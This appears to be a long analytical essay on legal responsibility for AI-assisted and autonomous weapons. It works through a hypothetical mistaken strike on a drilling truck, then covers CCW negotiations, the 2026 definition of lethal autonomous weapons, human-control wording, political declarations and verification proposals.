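Suppose an army uses lawful software to find mobile missile launchers, and a contractor retrains it. The contractor tests both versions on 2,000 harmless vehicles. The old version wrongly flags 60 (3%) and the new one 40 (2%). The test vehicles include 20 well-drilling trucks, which have long masts. The old version flags one of these trucks and the new one flags six. The contractor's notice gives only the overall improvement.

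A month later the software marks a drilling truck as a launcher. The lawyers who approved the software had assumed the officer would have ten minutes for each review, but the commander has since asked for more targets, and the officer now has 90 seconds. A second image, which the officer doesn't open, shows pipes stacked beside a well. The officer approves the strike, and the missile kills four workers.

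| Who | What they controlled | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's engineers | The retraining, the tests and the notice | That the new version flagged six of 20 drilling trucks, from their own results |
| Office that accepted the update | Whether to release it, and what results to demand | The same, if it had asked for results by type of vehicle |
| Commander | The number of targets and the time for each | That 90 seconds was far less than the lawyers had assumed |
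| Approving officer | Whether to approve, reject or ask for more time | What the second image showed, but not the new weakness |
| Missile crew | The launch | Almost nothing about the truck |

Matthias's argument does not fit this case, because the failure was predictable from a test that somebody had already run. No one appears to have committed a war crime either. The officer believed the truck was a launcher, so no subordinate committed a crime for which the commander could be liable under Article 28. There is plenty of fault, but it is divided among several people, each of whom had a small share and can point to someone else's.

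The commander probably deserves the most blame, because they removed the check that made the software acceptable and knew, or could have learned, that the lawyers relied on it. The officer's share depends on whether they could have asked for more time without being reprimanded. Automation bias makes the mistake easier to understand, but it is also a reason the commander should have allowed more time. The state should compensate the families, since opening an available image was surely a feasible precaution.

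The contractor's liability may depend on its notice. American courts protect a military supplier from some claims over defective designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. That defence would be weaker if an engineer saw the six drilling trucks and left them out of the notice, but it might still hold if nobody had sorted the results by type, which gives suppliers an incentive not to sort them. Lawsuits over deaths in combat face other barriers in American courts, so the families might never get as far as arguing about the notice.

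Suppose the same software had caused a strike on another drilling truck a week earlier. If an inquiry identified the cause and the commander read its findings but still allowed only 90 seconds, the second strike looks reckless. Some national courts could treat that as a crime, though the Rome Statute generally requires more than recklessness. If staff instead recorded that the first strike had destroyed a launcher, the commander can truthfully say that nothing suggested a problem, and the officer will again have no warning about drilling trucks.

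## What have states agreed about human control?

No treaty yet requires a person to approve an attack by a weapon that can choose its own targets. Governments have discussed such a rule mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its main text sets out procedures, and each of its five protocols deals with one kind of weapon and binds only the states that accept it. A protocol adopted in 1995, for instance, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently.

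The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any of them objects. This rule helps keep the main military powers in the talks, but it also lets them stop other states from using the convention to agree on rules among themselves. A power that would never join a protocol still has a reason to block it, because a treaty can influence allies, courts and arms buyers outside its membership.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, after which the parties set up the group of government experts that has done most of the work since.

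In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, two of which directly concern authority. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, throughout a weapon's lifecycle, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The other is that armed forces must operate these weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. The principles rule out blaming the software, but they don't establish which person is responsible for the strike on the drilling truck, because the engineer, the commander and the officer who approved it were all humans involved in the weapon's lifecycle.

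### The definition of September 2026

The experts adopted their latest text by consensus on September 4, 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It is a non-binding report containing "elements" for a possible future agreement. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the report's definition of these systems. The definition covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a person operating the system.

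Before the report was adopted, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put two interpretations on record, according to a United Nations transcript. The first was that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers built it for. The Phalanx gun is designed to shoot down missiles, but it could also destroy a crewed aircraft, so it presumably meets the definition.

His second reading concerned weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". Under this reading, the definition excludes a weapon sent against a formation that officers have identified, but includes one set to find any target in a category, such as missile launchers. This is clearer than the Pentagon's similar phrase, though it doesn't settle the case of the tanks that scatter before the swarm arrives.

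The wording also limits whose intervention matters. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that the draft prepared for 2026 replaced "user" with "operator". A commander who approves a search area and then has no further contact with the weapon is a user but would hardly count as its operator, so her approval would probably not take the weapon outside the definition.

### Does it cover software that proposes targets?

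Maven and similar programs seem to fall outside the definition when staff approve each target, because a person intervenes before the attack. On that reading, the strike on the school at Minab did not involve a lethal autonomous weapon, even if software recommended the target. A government could apparently exclude a weapon from the definition by adding an approval button, even if the operator had no time to think before pressing it.

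EJIL: Talk! identifies one way such software might still be covered. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested parts that a weapon needs to work. A weather station that helps a missile battery would probably not count, because the battery can fire without it. The new phrase, "operating together", could describe a much looser connection. Suppose a program sends a list of targets to an officer at 10:00 and coordinates straight to an armed drone at 11:00. It is probably outside the definition at 10:00 but may be part of an autonomous weapon at 11:00, and a state might then have to include it in a weapons review. In den Bosch said that the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but EJIL: Talk! points out that this is open to question, and states will probably argue about it again.

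### Control, judgement and the order of the words

For several years the central phrase in the talks was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), still required it. Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the draft did not ban weapons that make such control impossible. A ban would stop a state from building these weapons, whereas under a duty to exercise control it could build thousands and promise to use them carefully.

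In the last week of talks the phrase became "control and human judgment", which detaches "human" from "control". United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the debate, records the arguments. Israel said the old phrase encouraged people to read it as a demand for continuous supervision, whereas people can also exercise judgement when they design a system, plan a mission or switch a weapon on. Britain said armed forces control their weapons through many measures, only some of which are human mechanisms. Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text still made clear that people exercise the control.

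Ireland proposed that people should also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" while the system operates, which would have come close to requiring a late abort point. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. That is a good objection for a gun on a warship, but it doesn't apply to a drone that searches a forest for half an hour. The diplomats could have written an exception for the gun.

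The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, took a middle position. In its view, the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack but does not always require direct control over the weapon.

### Limits on targets, time and area

According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the draft that the experts took into their final week called for this control to be exercised through oversight by a "responsible chain of command" and restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and the number of engagements. The ICRC told the meeting that the draft set no maximum area or duration, and that some of the measures required only that a user "can" apply a limit. A drone whose software lets a commander limit its search to two square kilometres and 30 minutes would meet such a requirement even if the commander sent it to search a whole province for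 a day.

States disagreed about whether all the measures were required or could be selected to suit the situation. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" could make essential safeguards optional. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, because different situations call for different measures. By then the measures no longer included the limit on the number of engagements, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC wanted it restored.

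The ICRC also asked for two stricter rules, which it explains in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). One would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then, but it may be full of commuters when the weapon finds it. A tank is much less likely to change in this way. The rule would have a military disadvantage, since an army could not use these weapons against civilian lorries carrying ammunition.

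The other rule would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a serious risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. The draft report at the start of the final week included neither rule.

The text covers much more than the moment of attack. The July draft included testing in realistic and varied conditions and required the weapon's functions to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, In den Bosch described the adopted version in softer terms, as containing measures to reduce risk at various stages of the lifecycle, based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and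 anticipated effects, as well as measures on accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone. The drafts are therefore better evidence of what most states would accept than of what all states agreed to.

Turkey joined the consensus but stated for the record that "must" in the report referred only to obligations each state already had. It also said the report should not become the basis for a binding treaty. By contrast, Human Rights Watch concluded in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text was weaker than the discussions had been but good enough to start negotiating from.

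### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The parties met in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026, for the convention's Seventh Review Conference. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) traces the proposals after that. Løvold favours a treaty, and some of his account of the closed meetings is second-hand, but the changes in the proposals' wording are easy to follow.

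| Time | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same text, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
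| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions are gone |

In the final document, states gave the experts a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but no mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to the legal news service Jurist, states will decide whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished.

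The parties had already used the word "elaborate" in 2021, when they told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The 2023 mandate, repeated in United Nations (2025), was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The task has grown from measures to elements and then to a whole instrument, which gives some support to the Swiss foreign ministry's description of the outcome as a "significant step forward", quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). But nobody has accepted a duty to make the instrument binding, and any party can block it in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

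### Why the states disagree

Support for a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70. During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported or were open to a binding instrument. If all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up more than three-quarters of its members.

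Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group. They argue that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Austria wants to prevent states from interpreting those laws differently, and Panama said that without human control it would be hard to establish who was responsible for a war crime. Panama's argument is weaker than Austria's, since responsibility can be just as hard to establish when a person approves every target. In support of Austria's argument, lawyers already disagree about whether a commander can meet Article 57 duties hours before a strike, and a treaty could settle that.

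Russia says that existing law is enough. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that these weapons could reduce the harm of war. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose what form that control takes, which would leave every government to judge its own compliance. According to Løvold, the head of Russia's delegation in November reportedly had no instructions to agree to any negotiations.

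The United States preferred voluntary norms. It has long objected to "human control" as a standard, and did so again at an online meeting in May 2025 (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). In a 2018 paper for the experts, American officials argued that a weapon should carry out its commander's intentions, and that an operator who presses "approve" by reflex has control but exercises little judgement. The Patriot shootings support the second point, which is a good reason for a rule to require more than an operator's presence, but not for having no binding rule.

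China's position is less clear. In September it welcomed the experts' report and supported "continuous development of rules" by consensus, but did not ask for a treaty. In a 2022 paper it had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five features of such weapons, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it keeps learning in ways people do not expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the ban would not cover any weapon that people can stop after it has started.

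Løvold concludes that states which want a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. States negotiated the bans on anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) that way, and the UN General Assembly can start negotiations by a vote. Such a treaty could contain the ICRC's stricter rules, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined. Members could also leave, as five European countries that border Russia have withdrawn from the landmine treaty since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

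### Declarations and summits

The United States has put more effort into a non-binding text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It published the first version in February 2023 and the final one that November. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, though not Russia or China. Unlike the experts' definition, the declaration covers decision-support systems. It says that senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences, staff should learn about automation bias, and people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. All of these provisions would apply to a program like Maven. But the declaration does not require a person to approve an attack, and much of it resembles the Pentagon's own policy, so the United States gave up little by endorsing it.

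The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China backed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint". It calls for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over force. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a still more detailed final document. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

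Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America did not find that agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

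Even if both presidents meant what Bessent described, "involved" is a low standard. The officer with 90 seconds to check the drilling truck would meet it. Without an agreed text, each government can also decide later which decisions count as military.

### Could anyone check?

| Text | Who must decide | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | People stay responsible, within a chain of command | No procedure |
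| Experts' report, 2026 | People exercise "control and human judgment", by means that vary | Each state reviews its own weapons |
| US-led declaration, 2023 | Senior officials oversee serious uses; no rule on who approves an attack | Systems should be auditable, but by the state's own staff |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | "Appropriate" human involvement | Voluntary exchange of information |
| Shenzhen talks, 2026 | A human is "involved", in the American account | No text to compare conduct with |

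None of these texts specifies who must approve an attack, what rank they must hold or how much information they must have. National orders set those requirements, and armies keep most of these orders secret.

Checking compliance would be difficult even with a precise treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone waits for approval can depend on its software or its orders, and states are reluctant to show either. In September, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the experts' report required anyone to share source code or training data.

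Checks after an incident are more realistic. Each state could register a digital fingerprint of every mission order and engagement log with a neutral body at the time of the mission. The fingerprint would not reveal their contents, but if the state later disclosed the order for a disputed strike, investigators could confirm that nobody had rewritten it. They could then compare the area, time and type of target in the order with what the weapon hit. This method would not expose missions that the state never registered, and it would work only if the state agreed to disclose its records.
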